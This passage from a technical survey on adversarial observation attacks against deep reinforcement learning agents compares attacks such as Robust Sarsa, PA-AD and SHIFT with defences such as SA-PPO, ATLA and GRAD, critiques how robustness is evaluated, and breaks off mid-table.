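An attack has an objective, such as the largest possible change in the agent's action, and a search procedure for achieving it. Sun and colleagues say that an attack has an "optimal formulation" if every adversary that achieves the objective exactly also minimises the agent's return from every state. They proved that four types of older heuristic attack can miss the strongest adversary in some environments, even with a perfect search. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning has an optimal formulation, but its training may still end at a poor solution. A high reward under attack can therefore mean that the agent is robust, that the attack had the wrong objective, or that its search failed.

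Comparing an agent's reward under attack with its natural reward reveals some failed attacks. An attacker can always leave the observation unchanged, so the strongest attack can never leave the agent with more than its natural reward. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues measured a natural reward of 4,292 for SA-PPO on Ant, but 4,986 under random noise, 4,805 under the critic attack and 4,662 under MAD. All three attacks raised the agent's reward, so those scores give no information about its worst case.

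### From random noise to Robust Sarsa

The random-noise attack adds an independent random number within the budget to each part of the observation. It doesn't search for a damaging perturbation, so it serves mainly as a baseline that every other attack should beat.

The critic attack looks for the observation that makes the agent take the action with the lowest Q value. Under an l_∞ budget, it starts from the true state s and repeats the step

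ŝ^(k+1) = Π( ŝ^(k) − η · sign(∇Q(s, π(ŝ^(k)))) )

where the gradient is taken with respect to ŝ^(k) and η is the step size. With an exact Q function and a perfect search, this would find the most harmful action for the current step. In practice, Q is usually the critic left over from training. Zhang and colleagues objected in 2020 that the agent does not use this critic when it acts. Two robots with identical policies but different critics could therefore receive different robustness scores. The PPO version minimises V(ŝ) instead, so it has the wrong objective even if its critic is perfect.

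MAD needs no critic. It uses SGLD to maximise the quantity that SA-PPO penalises, the weighted squared distance between the policy's mean actions at s and ŝ. But a large change in action may do little harm. Suppose one false observation shifts the torque in a raised leg by 0.4, and another shifts the torque in the landing ankle by 0.1. If both torques have the same variance, MAD selects the first observation, even if only the second would make the robot fall.

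RS uses a critic again, but trains a new one for the frozen agent. The attacker runs the agent, records each step together with the next action a′, and fits Q by minimising

Σ [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]² + λ Σ max_{â near a} [ Q(s, â) − Q(s, a) ]²

The first term comes from Sarsa, a standard method for learning the Q function of a fixed policy. The second penalises the largest change in Q that a small change in the action can cause, for example a change of up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues computed this maximum with output bounds, then ran the critic attack with the new Q function. The weight λ needs tuning because the slope of Q may be mostly noise if λ is too small, and Q becomes too flat to distinguish good actions from bad ones if λ is too large. They therefore trained Q functions with several values of λ and kept the one that did the most damage. Even a well-tuned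 RS attack doesn't account for later perturbations, because its Q function is learned as if the agent sees true observations from the next step onwards.

A hybrid attack maximises a weighted mixture of the RS and MAD objectives. In 2020 tests on Hopper, it reduced plain PPO's reward to 734, compared with 779 for RS and 1,505 for MAD.

The next table shows how three HalfCheetah agents fared in the 2021 tests at ε = 0.15.

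| Attack | Plain PPO | Adversarially trained PPO | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,117 | 5,241 | 3,632 |
| Random noise | 5,486 | 2,910 | 3,619 |
| Critic | 5,761 | 5,440 | 3,589 |
| MAD | 1,836 | 1,773 | 3,624 |
| RS | 489 | 1,602 | 3,283 |
| Learned adversary | −660 | 447 | 3,028 |

The adversarially trained agent was trained against the critic attack. A researcher who tested it with only that attack would have concluded that it was immune, although random noise cuts its reward by almost half. The critic attack was a poor test in general, since it did less damage than random noise to half of the 28 agents in the full 2021 results.

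### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradient gives an attacker no useful direction even though a harmful input lies within the budget. For example, a controller might convert an observed lean x into a torque of tanh(100x). At x = 0.1, the torque is so close to 1 that the gradient computed in single precision is exactly zero. With a budget of 0.2, FGSM leaves the observation unchanged, as does PGD if it starts at the true observation. Yet any observation below zero reverses the torque, and uniform random noise within the budget produces one a quarter of the time.

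The same flat spot can make a smoothness penalty ineffective during training. If the penalty relies on a gradient search near the true observation, it would be almost zero for this controller, so training could reduce it by masking the gradient instead of making the policy smooth. Output bounds avoid this problem because they show that the torque can range from −1 to 1 when x is between −0.1 and 0.3.

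A critic can also have misleading gradients. Zhang and colleagues list "obfuscated gradients", another name for gradient masking, among the reasons why critic attacks fail. To test whether a smooth critic matters, they attacked the same agents using Sarsa critics trained with and without the robustness penalty. On Inverted Pendulum, a plain DDPG agent kept its full reward of 1,000 when the critic was trained without the penalty, but only 92 when it was trained with it (RS). An SA-DDPG agent trained on output bounds kept 1,000 under both attacks. The attack without the penalty therefore failed to distinguish the fragile DDPG agent from the SA-DDPG agent, which withstood every attack in the paper.

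The penalty also made the attack much stronger against PPO on Hopper, lowering the plain agent's reward from 2,757 to 779 and the SA-PPO agent's from 3,643 to 1,403. On Humanoid, however, it weakened the attack against plain PPO. The agent earned 716 when the critic lacked the penalty and 1,036 under RS, which includes it. The paper gives this agent's reward under the best attack as 884 rather than 716 because the main comparison leaves out the version without the penalty.

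Another warning sign is an attack that does more damage with less access to the agent. Snooping runs MAD on an imitation of the agent, so it never uses the agent's own gradients. In the 2021 results, about two thirds of the 28 agents earned less reward under Snooping than under direct MAD, though the difference was often small. Masked gradients could explain this, but so could the fact that the largest change in action is not always the most harmful. Measuring how much each attack changed the action would help to distinguish between these explanations.

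### How stronger attacks lowered the scores

The next table shows results for two defences at fixed budgets as researchers added stronger attacks. Each figure is the lowest reward found up to that point. "Older attacks" are random noise, the critic attack, MAD, Snooping and RS. ATLA refers to the version with an LSTM and a regulariser. The budgets are 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for the other two robots.

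| Agent | Natural reward | Older attacks | With the learned adversary | With PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO, Hopper | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| SA-PPO, Walker2d | 4,487 | 3,668 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| SA-PPO, HalfCheetah | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| SA-PPO, Ant | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| ATLA, Hopper | 3,291 | 2,073 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| ATLA, Walker2d | 3,842 | 3,239 | 3,239 | 1,224 |
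| ATLA, HalfCheetah | 6,157 | 4,806 | 4,806 | 2,576 |
| ATLA, Ant | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |

The PA-AD figures for SA-PPO come from Liang and colleagues' 2022 comparison, which repeats the natural and MAD rewards from 2021 exactly, so the agents seem to be the same. PA-AD lowered all eight scores and reduced ATLA's reward on Ant by 94%. Plain PPO's reward on Ant also fell, from 268 under RS to −872 under the learned adversary and −2,580 under PA-AD. SA-PPO still does better than plain PPO on Ant, but both scores are now negative.

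Stronger attacks can also change which defence looks better. On Walker2d, SA-PPO led ATLA by 429 points under the older attacks, but ATLA led by 331 once Zhang and colleagues added the learned adversary.

WocaR and PROTECTED score higher on Ant, but the strongest attack in the papers reporting those scores was PA-AD. A better attack could lower them, as happened to SA-PPO's 3,412, which was measured under RS, the strongest attack of 2020. Liu and colleagues' 2024 comparison gives ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR the same Ant scores as the 2021 and 2022 papers, so it appears to reuse the old measurements.

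Scores from different papers are not always consistent. In 2020 the hybrid attack lowered the reward of an SA-PPO agent on Walker2d to 2,076, but the supposedly stronger tests of 2021 gave 2,908 for SA-PPO at the same budget. The two papers probably tested different agents, so these scores are weak evidence about which attacks were stronger. Under random noise, the reward was 4,475 in 2020 and 4,867 in 2021, with standard deviations below 50. Both papers report a natural reward of 4,487 with a standard deviation of 61, but this result may have been copied from one paper to the other.

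### What a sound test needs

A test should include attacks designed for the particular defence. Zhang and colleagues partly did this by tuning the learned adversary's settings for each agent. For ATLA agents, they tried learning rates between 0.3 and 3 times those of the adversary used in training. For agents trained without an adversary, they applied the same range to the agent's own learning rates. However, all these adversaries used the same basic method. PA-AD then did much more damage by using the agent's gradients, which suggests that trying many settings of one attack does not replace trying a different attack.

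Researchers also need to train many agents with each method, because two runs with identical settings can differ greatly in robustness. If only one run in five produces a robust agent, 21 runs have a 99% chance of producing at least one, so a paper that reported its best run would make an unreliable method look successful. Reporting the median agent avoids this. The standard deviations in the 2020 and 2021 results do not measure this variation, because they are calculated over 50 episodes of one agent.

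The ATLA agent without memory averaged a reward of 2,170 under the RS attack on HalfCheetah, with a standard deviation of 2,097 across episodes. This spread suggests that the robot ran fairly well in some episodes and failed almost completely in others. Someone deploying the robot would need to know how often it fails, which the average does not show.

Testing at several budgets also checks the attack. Every perturbation allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one, so the reward under the strongest attack cannot rise as ε grows. If the measured reward rises by more than chance would explain, the search has missed the strongest attack at the larger budget. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues attacked their PPO agents over a range of budgets, and SA-PPO's lowest reward was higher than plain PPO's at every budget.

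Evaluations need to report natural reward alongside reward under attack, both as absolute figures, because percentages alone can mislead. One of the 2020 Hopper agents, trained under attack at every step, kept 59% of its natural reward under the strongest attack, while plain PPO kept only 23%. But the agent trained under attack had never learned to hop. Its natural reward was 6.1, compared with 3,168 for plain PPO.

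### RoAd-RL: a shared benchmark without training-time defences

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) introduced an open-source library that runs different agents, attacks and defences through the same tests. Its June 2026 benchmark covers DQN, PPO and SAC agents in two environments. In LunarLander, the agent lands a spacecraft using eight observed numbers, and in Highway, it drives in traffic using 25.

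The benchmark combines six trained agents with four attack settings and eight defence settings, for 192 configurations. The attack settings are no attack, FGSM, ten-step PGD and JSMA, which changes only the few observed numbers that most affect the agent's output. All the defences are filters that alter the observation before it reaches an already trained agent. Each configuration ran for 600 episodes, spread over five budgets from 0 to 0.05.

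Mohan and colleagues score each configuration by dividing the area under its curve of reward against ε by the area for the same agent without an attack or filter. A score of 1 means no loss, and a negative score means the average return was negative. The table shows some of the results. "Averaging" replaces each observation with the mean of the last three, and "rounding" stores each number in four bits. "Clipping" limits unusual values, and the detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one it accepted.

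| Agent and attack | No filter | Averaging | Rounding | Clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| LunarLander SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| Highway DQN, PGD | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.911 | 0.988 | 0.979 |
| Highway SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

Several filters did more harm than the attacks. With the detector, the LunarLander DQN agent scored about −2.02 under all three attacks, so the damage came almost entirely from the filter. A lander that keeps receiving old observations steers based on its past position. Averaging almost halved the score of the SAC agent in Highway, an agent the attacks had barely affected, although Mohan and colleagues conclude that averaging performs consistently well.

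Averaging may also help only when the attacker ignores the filter. If the attacker shifts a number by +ε, −ε and +ε over three steps, the filter reduces the shift to ε/3. An attacker who knows about the filter can add +ε at every step, which leaves the average shift at ε. Mohan and colleagues do not describe any attacks adapted to the filters.

Their PGD attack may also be weak. On the LunarLander DQN agent, it did less damage than single-step FGSM, with scores of 0.848 under PGD and 0.793 under FGSM. PGD takes ten steps of size ε/10, so a number in the observation reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient never changes sign. FGSM moves every number with a non-zero gradient straight to the edge. Zhang and colleagues also describe dividing ε by the number of steps in their DQN tests. They found that 50 steps did no more damage than ten to their most robust agents, but under this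 rule the steps shrink as their number grows, so extra steps do not let the attack move any further.

The summary score can hide a complete failure. An agent that keeps all its reward up to ε = 0.025 and then declines steadily to zero at ε = 0.05 scores 0.75, about the same as the SAC agent with averaging in LunarLander. A perfect score can also be misleading. In the published results, the PPO agent in Highway scored 1.000 under every attack with every filter, including the detector that ruined other agents' performance, but it may have learned to drive almost without using its observations.

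RoAd-RL cannot yet show which training-time defence works best. Mohan and colleagues leave adversarial training to future work and train their agents in the ordinary way, with no smoothness penalty or output bounds. Researchers could load an SA-PPO or ATLA agent into the library, but its three attacks would be an easy test because none of them plans ahead or searches for low-value actions. To find out which defence works best, researchers would first have to add RS, learned adversaries and PA-AD, and train several agents per method. In the papers discussed here, the comparisons of training-time defences under such attacks come from groups proposing their own defences. In the most reliable of these comparisons, researchers apply the same attacks to every agent and try as hard to break the new defence as the old ones.

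## Perturbations outside the budget used in training

Attacks such as RS and PA-AD stay within a fixed budget, but an attacker or a faulty sensor may change the observation in ways that training did not cover, for example by altering each pixel by more than the budget allows, rotating the image or removing a car from it.

### A larger ε or another norm

Training at one radius does little to make an agent robust to much larger perturbations. RADIAL's penalty can be used to estimate roughly how much extra protection to expect. Let D be the gap between the values of two actions, and suppose their output bounds approach each other by wε as the budget ε grows. The penalty is zero when wε is at most D/2, but an attack can change the action only if wε exceeds D. If training at 1/255 brings the penalty to zero, the action is therefore safe up to about 2/255, and nothing in the loss extends that limit.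 The factor of two is approximate because real bounds widen only roughly in proportion to ε.

A larger training radius is not necessarily safer. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained at one constant magnitude also did poorly against much smaller perturbations.

Protection under one norm also transfers poorly to another. A proof for an l_∞ budget of 1/255 covers every l_2 perturbation of length up to 1/255. It also covers changing all 7,056 pixels of an 84 × 84 frame by one grey level, which has an l_2 length of √7,056/255 = 84/255. An attacker with an l_2 budget of 84/255 could instead change one pixel by 84 grey levels, or 49 pixels by 12 levels each, and the proof covers neither. In Pong, where the ball covers only a few pixels, this might be enough to hide it. The robot comparisons of SA-PPO, ATLA and WocaR used only l_∞ budgets, so they do not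 test this weakness.

In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) raised the l_∞ budget fifteenfold against DP-DQN, a Freeway agent. DP-DQN cleans each frame with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise, and then follows a deliberately pessimistic policy. MinBest is an attack that lowers the score of the agent's preferred action.

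| Attack | Reward, 1/255 | Reward, 15/255 | Actions changed, 1/255 | Actions changed, 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 30.0 | 29.0 | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| MinBest | 30.2 | 29.4 | 3.7% | 7.3% |
| PA-AD | 30.8 | 29.0 | 6.5% | 10.3% |

The agent lost less than two points under the larger budget, but some of this apparent robustness may come from weak attacks. PGD changed slightly fewer actions at 15/255 than at 1/255, which suggests that its search failed, perhaps because the denoising makes the gradient hard to use.

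### Brightness, blur, rotation and shift

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, altered Atari screens with simple image changes that need no knowledge of the agent's network. They were changes of brightness and contrast, median blur, rotation, shifts of a pixel or two, compression artefacts and slight changes of perspective. The impact of a change is the share of the possible score that it costs:

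impact = (normal score − score after the change) / (normal score − lowest possible score)

Ordinary agents were very sensitive. In Bank Heist, rotating the screen by 1.4 degrees had an impact of 0.997, and shifting it by one pixel in each direction had an impact of 0.985. A Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the agent's action, had an impact of 0.982.

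Korkmaz then applied the same changes to agents trained with SA-DDQN (the SA-DQN penalty applied to double DQN, a variant of DQN) and with RADIAL. Each number below is a mean over ten runs.

| Change | Bank Heist: plain | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Pong: plain | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
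| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shift | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In these figures, robust training gives almost no protection against most of the changes. This is not evidence that it makes agents more fragile, because the changes ruin nearly every agent's performance. The clearest difference is in favour of robust training, as blur barely affected SA-DDQN in Bank Heist.

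Korkmaz bases the claim that defended agents are more fragile on a second experiment, which varied the strength of each change. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness made the adversarially trained agents collapse but hardly affected the plain ones. The other brightness settings in the paper imply a scale from 0 to 255, so adding 3.1 to every pixel is an l_∞ perturbation of roughly 3/255. If the agents trained at the usual 1/255, they collapsed under a uniform change about three times their training budget. The brightness experiment is therefore also a test of a larger ε, and adversarial training made the agents do worse on it.

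Korkmaz explains the result through spatial frequency. Adversarial perturbations mostly add fine-grained detail, while a change in brightness affects the whole picture evenly. Training against adversarial perturbations may leave the agent more vulnerable to brightness changes. SA-DDQN's resistance to blur, which also acts on fine detail, fits this explanation, but RADIAL's failure under the same blur in Bank Heist does not. Korkmaz measured how the image changes differ in frequency, but did not test the explanation directly by varying the frequencies used in training.

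Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, summarise this line of work as showing that adversarial training substantially limits generalisation. Korkmaz returned to the subject in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), but the papers share an author, so they are not independent confirmation.

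Sun and colleagues ran four of the changes on their own agents, which is the closest thing to an outside check. The third agent in each game is DMBP, which uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the true frame from recent observations. Each figure is the game score.

| Change | Pong: DQN | SA-DQN | DMBP | Freeway: DQN | SA-DQN | DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 27.2 |
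| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 | 18 | 27 | 33.2 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 21 | 27.6 |
| Shift by one pixel | −21 | −21 | 17.8 | 26 | 24 | 27.2 |

SA-DQN did better than plain DQN in five of the eight comparisons and worse in two, both in Freeway. Under changed brightness in Pong, it scored 11, while the plain agent lost every point. This conflicts with the idea that robust training generally makes agents more fragile to brightness, but it is not a failed replication, because Sun and colleagues used a milder rotation in Pong than Korkmaz did and did not repeat the gradual increase in brightness. Most of their DQN and SA-DQN scores have a standard deviation of zero, so the repeated runs may have been nearly identical episodes. Together, the two sets of results suggest that the effect of robust training depends on the game, the change and its strength.

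DMBP coped with all four changes in Pong, although its diffusion model had been trained only on clean frames. For larger rotations of 3 degrees and shifts of two pixels, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the model on rotated and shifted images, after which the agent scored 20 and 18.8 respectively.

### Images with a changed meaning

Tilting a Pong screen leaves the ball in the same place relative to the paddles. In November 2025, Sun and colleagues presented SHIFT, an attack that can move the ball or remove it. It builds each false frame as follows:

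1. Before the attack, a diffusion model learns from undisturbed play to generate the next frame from the previous four frames and actions. For one example in ten, the program hides this history, so the model also learns to generate frames without it.
2. During the attack, the model starts from random noise and removes it in five steps. Each step mixes an estimate based on the history with one that ignores it.
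3. At each step, the program also adjusts the image to lower Q(s, π(ŝ)), as in the critic attack.
4. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild normal frames, then checks the image. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so the program adjusts the frame to reduce the rebuilding error.

The history and the autoencoder keep the image plausible, while the third step makes it harmful. The diffusion model is specific to one environment, but an attacker can reuse it against different agents in that environment. However, the attacker needs the true state at every step, as well as the agent's policy and Q function.

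SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true history, so the frame stays close to reality except for the detail that matters. In AirSim, a driving simulator, it removed the pedestrians and bicycles at a crossing from the frames. SHIFT-I uses the history the agent has been shown, so its false frames are consistent with one another. In the same scene, it made the car appear to have already passed the crossing.

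The next table gives the reward under SHIFT-O and then SHIFT-I, with an attack at every step. The defences include three that act during training (SA-DQN, WocaR and CAR-DQN) and two that use diffusion models.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | Bank Heist | AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN, no attack | 21 | 34.1 | 680 | 40.3 |
| Plain DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 1.2 / 12.2 | 0 / 0 | 9.8 / 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 3 / 0 | 5.4 / 3.7 |
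| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 20.2 / 20.2 | 6 / 0 | 5.2 / 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 / −21.0 | 10.2 / 15.0 | 12 / 0 | 0.9 / 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 / −21.0 | 21.8 / 10.6 | 15 / 0 | 18.8 / 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 / −20.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 | 20 / 0 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* reports that agents trained with the same three defences kept most or all of their reward in Pong and Bank Heist under l_∞ attacks at 1/255. Sun and colleagues tested different agents, and their undefended Bank Heist agent was much weaker to begin with, but the drop to nearly the lowest possible score in both games is too large for that difference to explain.

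Freeway is the exception. SA-DQN and WocaR lost only 43% and 41% of the plain agent's normal score there, although Sun and colleagues claim that SHIFT lowers rewards by more than 50%. Sun and colleagues also attacked these two defences less strongly than plain DQN, setting the strength of the third step to 4.5 rather than 6. The defences' scores of about 20 are not impressive either, since one of Oikarinen and colleagues' Freeway agents scored 21.75 apparently without responding to the screen.

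In AirSim, all three training-time defences scored below plain DQN under both versions of SHIFT. The results do not include the defended agents' natural rewards, so it is unclear whether SHIFT hurt them more or whether they drove worse from the start. SHIFT also works against PPO. In Highway, a PPO agent protected by DMBP had a natural reward of 22.5, which fell to 16.8 under MAD, 4.4 under SHIFT-O and 2.5 under SHIFT-I.

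Sun and colleagues also limited SHIFT to attacking the quarter of steps where the choice of action matters most. In Doom, SHIFT-O under this limit left most agents close to the undefended score of 75, whereas attacking every step drove every agent's score far below zero. SHIFT-I remained much more damaging at the lower rate. However, it keeps sending invented frames between attacks to stay consistent with the earlier ones, so the agent still never sees the real frames.

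The evidence that the images are plausible is mixed. In Freeway, the autoencoder's average error was about 1.0 for both versions of SHIFT and 3.45 for PGD at 1/255, but SHIFT explicitly minimises this error, so the comparison favours it. Two independent checks for unusual jumps between consecutive frames detected PGD at 15/255 but not SHIFT. A detector of diffusion-generated images, trained only on ordinary generated frames, flagged over 95% of such frames but under 5% of SHIFT's. A defender could train a new detector on SHIFT's output.

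SHIFT is also limited by its speed. It takes about 0.2 seconds per frame on an RTX 3090 graphics card, which Sun and colleagues consider fast enough for real-time use. But an Atari agent that acts on every fourth frame of a game running at 60 frames per second makes a decision about every 0.07 seconds, so the attack would have to run about three times faster to keep up.

Part of the lost reward is unavoidable. If the attacker erases a pedestrian, a policy that uses only the current image has no information about when to brake. Memory could help against SHIFT-O, because a pedestrian who was in view a moment ago should not vanish. It helps less against SHIFT-I, whose frames are consistent with what the agent has already seen. Sun and colleagues describe a trade-off in which no known attack fully manages to change the image's meaning, fit the agent's history and stay close to the true frame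 at once.

### Perturbations linked across time

An ordinary budget lets the attacker push a reading to one extreme at one step and to the other at the next. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, compare this to a wind that blows hard to the southeast and a moment later to the northwest. They added a second limit, ε̄, on how far the perturbation p_t may move between steps:

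‖p_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖p_{t+1} − p_t‖ ≤ ε̄

ε̄ is usually set to ε/5. At ε = 0.075 and ε̄ = 0.015, moving a false reading from one extreme to the other takes ten steps. This restriction also helps an agent with memory, because the change between consecutive readings is wrong by at most 0.015, compared with 0.15 without the restriction. The agent can therefore judge its movement much more accurately than its position.

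Liang and colleagues found that their linked attack hurt a WocaR agent most when the limit ε̄ was about 0.02, and did less damage as they loosened it. They explain that a tighter limit leaves the attacker fewer options to search. Every linked attack also fits the ordinary budget, so the strongest unlinked attack must do at least as much damage. The unlinked attacker had therefore missed stronger attacks it was allowed to use, which means the older tests were too easy even within their own budget.

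Their defence, GRAD, treats training as a game in which the agent and the adversary each keep a growing set of policies. It uses an existing method called policy space response oracles:

1. Measure the agent's reward for every pairing of an agent policy with an adversary policy.
2. Find the Nash equilibrium of this table, which gives each side a random mix of its policies.
3. Train a new agent policy against the adversary's mix and add it to the agent's set.
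4. Train a new adversary against the agent's mix, add it to the adversary's set, and return to step 1.

Suppose policy A earns 100 against one adversary and 20 against another, while policy B earns 40 and 80. An adversary that knows the agent's choice can limit A to 20 and B to 40. If the agent uses A a third of the time and B two thirds, it earns 60 on average against either adversary. Keeping old adversaries in the table also makes the agent less likely to forget how to handle them. Liang and colleagues proved that GRAD converges to an approximate equilibrium when the numbers of steps and actions are finite, but the proof does not cover the continuous actions of their robots.

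Under linked observation attacks on five simulated robots, GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than that of the strongest earlier method. The paper reports its main results only as graphs, but gives exact figures for a further test in which the attacker must keep each perturbation close to the average of the previous ten.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
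| PA-ATLA | 2,334 | 2,137 | 3,669 | 2,689 | 1,573 |
| WocaR-PPO | 2,256 | 2,619 | 4,228 | 3,229 | 2,017 |
| GRAD | 2,869 | 3,134 | 4,439 | 3,617 | 2,736 |

GRAD's lead over the better of the other two ranges from 5% on HalfCheetah to 36% on Humanoid. When Liang and colleagues raised ε on Hopper and Humanoid, every agent lost reward, but GRAD stayed ahead. Longer training may explain some of this advantage. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the three easier robots and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, compared with 2 million and 10 million for the ATLA baselines. Training GRAD took about 20 hours on a V100 graphics card for the easier robots and 40 for the others.

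GRAD was more robust to some physical changes than to others. With altered joint stiffness, it kept 96% of its natural reward on Walker2d and 77% on Hopper. When Liang and colleagues limited the range of HalfCheetah's back actuator, GRAD's reward fell from 6,047 to 1,369. Two versions of a method designed for changed dynamics did worse, at 768 and 1,143.

Nobody has shown whether GRAD would withstand SHIFT. Sun and colleagues left GRAD out of their tests because they thought training it on images would take too much compute. Linking added little to PA-AD in their Freeway test against DP-DQN. At a budget of 15/255, the reward was 28.5 with linking and 29.0 without it.

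### Whether an l_p ball is a sensible threat model

The best argument for l_p balls is that they make claims precise. Two groups that both test at an l_∞ budget of 1/255 allow the same perturbations, and a program can compute output bounds that hold for all of them. The ball also describes the error of some sensors fairly well. If a manufacturer guarantees that a joint sensor is accurate to within half a degree, an l_∞ budget of half a degree covers every error the guarantee allows, including a constant offset and a slow drift.

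Even for such a sensor, the ball allows combinations of errors that are very unlikely by accident, such as all 111 of Ant's observed numbers being pushed in the most harmful directions at every step. Training for that case may make the robot needlessly cautious, which is Liang and colleagues' objection to unlinked perturbations. The ball also leaves out common faults, such as a sensor that fails and reports zero, because the error can be far larger than ε.

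The l_p model fits images less well. Researchers originally limited the l_p size of a perturbation so that people would not notice it, but the size of a change in pixel values is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a white line on a black background by one pixel changes some pixels by the full range, so the shift has the largest possible l_∞ size. Korkmaz compared images with LPIPS, a measure that uses the internal activations of an image network and tracks human judgements of similarity. In Pong, a slight change of perspective had an LPIPS distance of 0.014 from the original, while the Carlini–Wagner attack had a distance of 0.613. In Bank Heist, however, blurring the screen produced a larger distance than the attack did.

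The choice of norm also affects which attacks look small. Suppose erasing a car changes 50 pixels by 0.4 each on a scale from 0 to 1. This change has an l_∞ norm of 102/255 but an l_2 norm of only 2.8. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame by 15/255 leaves the car visible but has a larger l_2 norm of 4.9.

An attacker who can rewrite the whole image would stay within ε only to avoid detection. A better model would therefore limit how noticeable the attack is to the agent or its operator. Sun and colleagues propose such a limit, based on how far a false frame lies from any frame the environment can produce. Nobody can list all those frames for a realistic environment, so they use autoencoder errors and similarity scores instead, which depend on the particular networks used. A group with a different autoencoder therefore could not reproduce the limit exactly, as it could a budget of 1/255.

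## Why measured robustness is not a guarantee

The reward an agent earns under attack is only an upper bound on its worst-case reward. A guarantee requires a lower bound that holds for every attack within the budget. Adversarial training and smoothness penalties do not provide one, even with longer training. Other methods give provable lower bounds on reward, but only for small budgets and for agents that add random noise to their own observations.

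### Untested attacks and unvisited states

An agent that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to others. Researchers who try 200 adversaries without success cannot conclude that 99.5% of all adversaries would fail, because they did not sample the 200 at random from all possible adversaries. All 200 may share a weakness, as the learned adversaries that PA-AD later outperformed on Ant probably did.

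Smoothness penalties cover only the states the agent visits in training, but an attacked agent visits others. Suppose a walking robot leans dangerously in one of every 10,000 unattacked steps. In that state, a false observation can change its action completely (a total variation distance of 1), while in all other states the distance is at most 0.05. The average over the recorded steps is at most about 0.05, so the policy looks smooth. An attacker can use the small changes to make the robot lean more often, and then use the large change to knock it over.

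Training under attack exposes the agent to some of these states, but only those the training adversary leads it to. A different adversary may lead it to others. This may be one reason PA-ATLA agents, which were trained against PA-AD, did worse on Hopper under an older learned attack than under PA-AD itself.

### What the total-variation theorem guarantees

The theorem behind the SA-PPO penalty does cover every state and every attack. It limits the lost return to α · D, where D is the largest total variation distance that any allowed observation can cause in any state. At γ = 0.99, the constant is

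α = 2[1 + 0.99/0.01²] · max |R| = 19,802 · max |R|

Every return lies between −100 and 100 times max |R|, so two returns can differ by at most 200 times max |R|. The theorem's bound is therefore informative only if D is below 200/19,802, or about 0.01. If rewards are never negative, D must be below about 0.005. Restoring the factor missing from the published proof makes the first threshold exactly 1 − γ, so it shrinks as the agent gives more weight to future rewards.

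For a robot whose torque has a standard deviation of 0.5, a distance of 0.01 corresponds to a shift of about 0.013 in the mean torque. The theorem guarantees nothing if a false observation in any state can shift the mean by more than that. To limit the loss to a twentieth of the possible range, the shift would have to stay below about 0.0006.

A sharper proof helps less than one might hope. Imagine running the attacked and unattacked agents side by side with the same random numbers, so that they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − D at each step. Their episodes are identical until the first difference, which gives

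lost return ≤ 2 · max |R| · D / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γD)]

At γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, the limit is about 100 times max |R|, or half the possible range. At D = 0.1, it is 92% of the range. Some environments reach this limit exactly, such as one where the first wrong action changes every later reward from 1 to −1. Any useful guarantee must therefore use information about the environment as well as the smoothness of the policy.

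### When the best policy has to be random

Zhang and colleagues used their three-state example to show how much observation attacks change the problem. In state S1 the agent earns 1 for moving on and nothing for staying. In S2 and S3 it earns 1 for staying and nothing for moving on. Moving on leads from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3 and from S3 back to S1. The adversary may show any of the three states at any time. (The paper's printed list of transitions conflicts with these rules, but its values follow them.)

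The table gives the return from each starting state under the strongest adversary, at γ = 0.99. The last row is not in the paper but follows from the same equations.

| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
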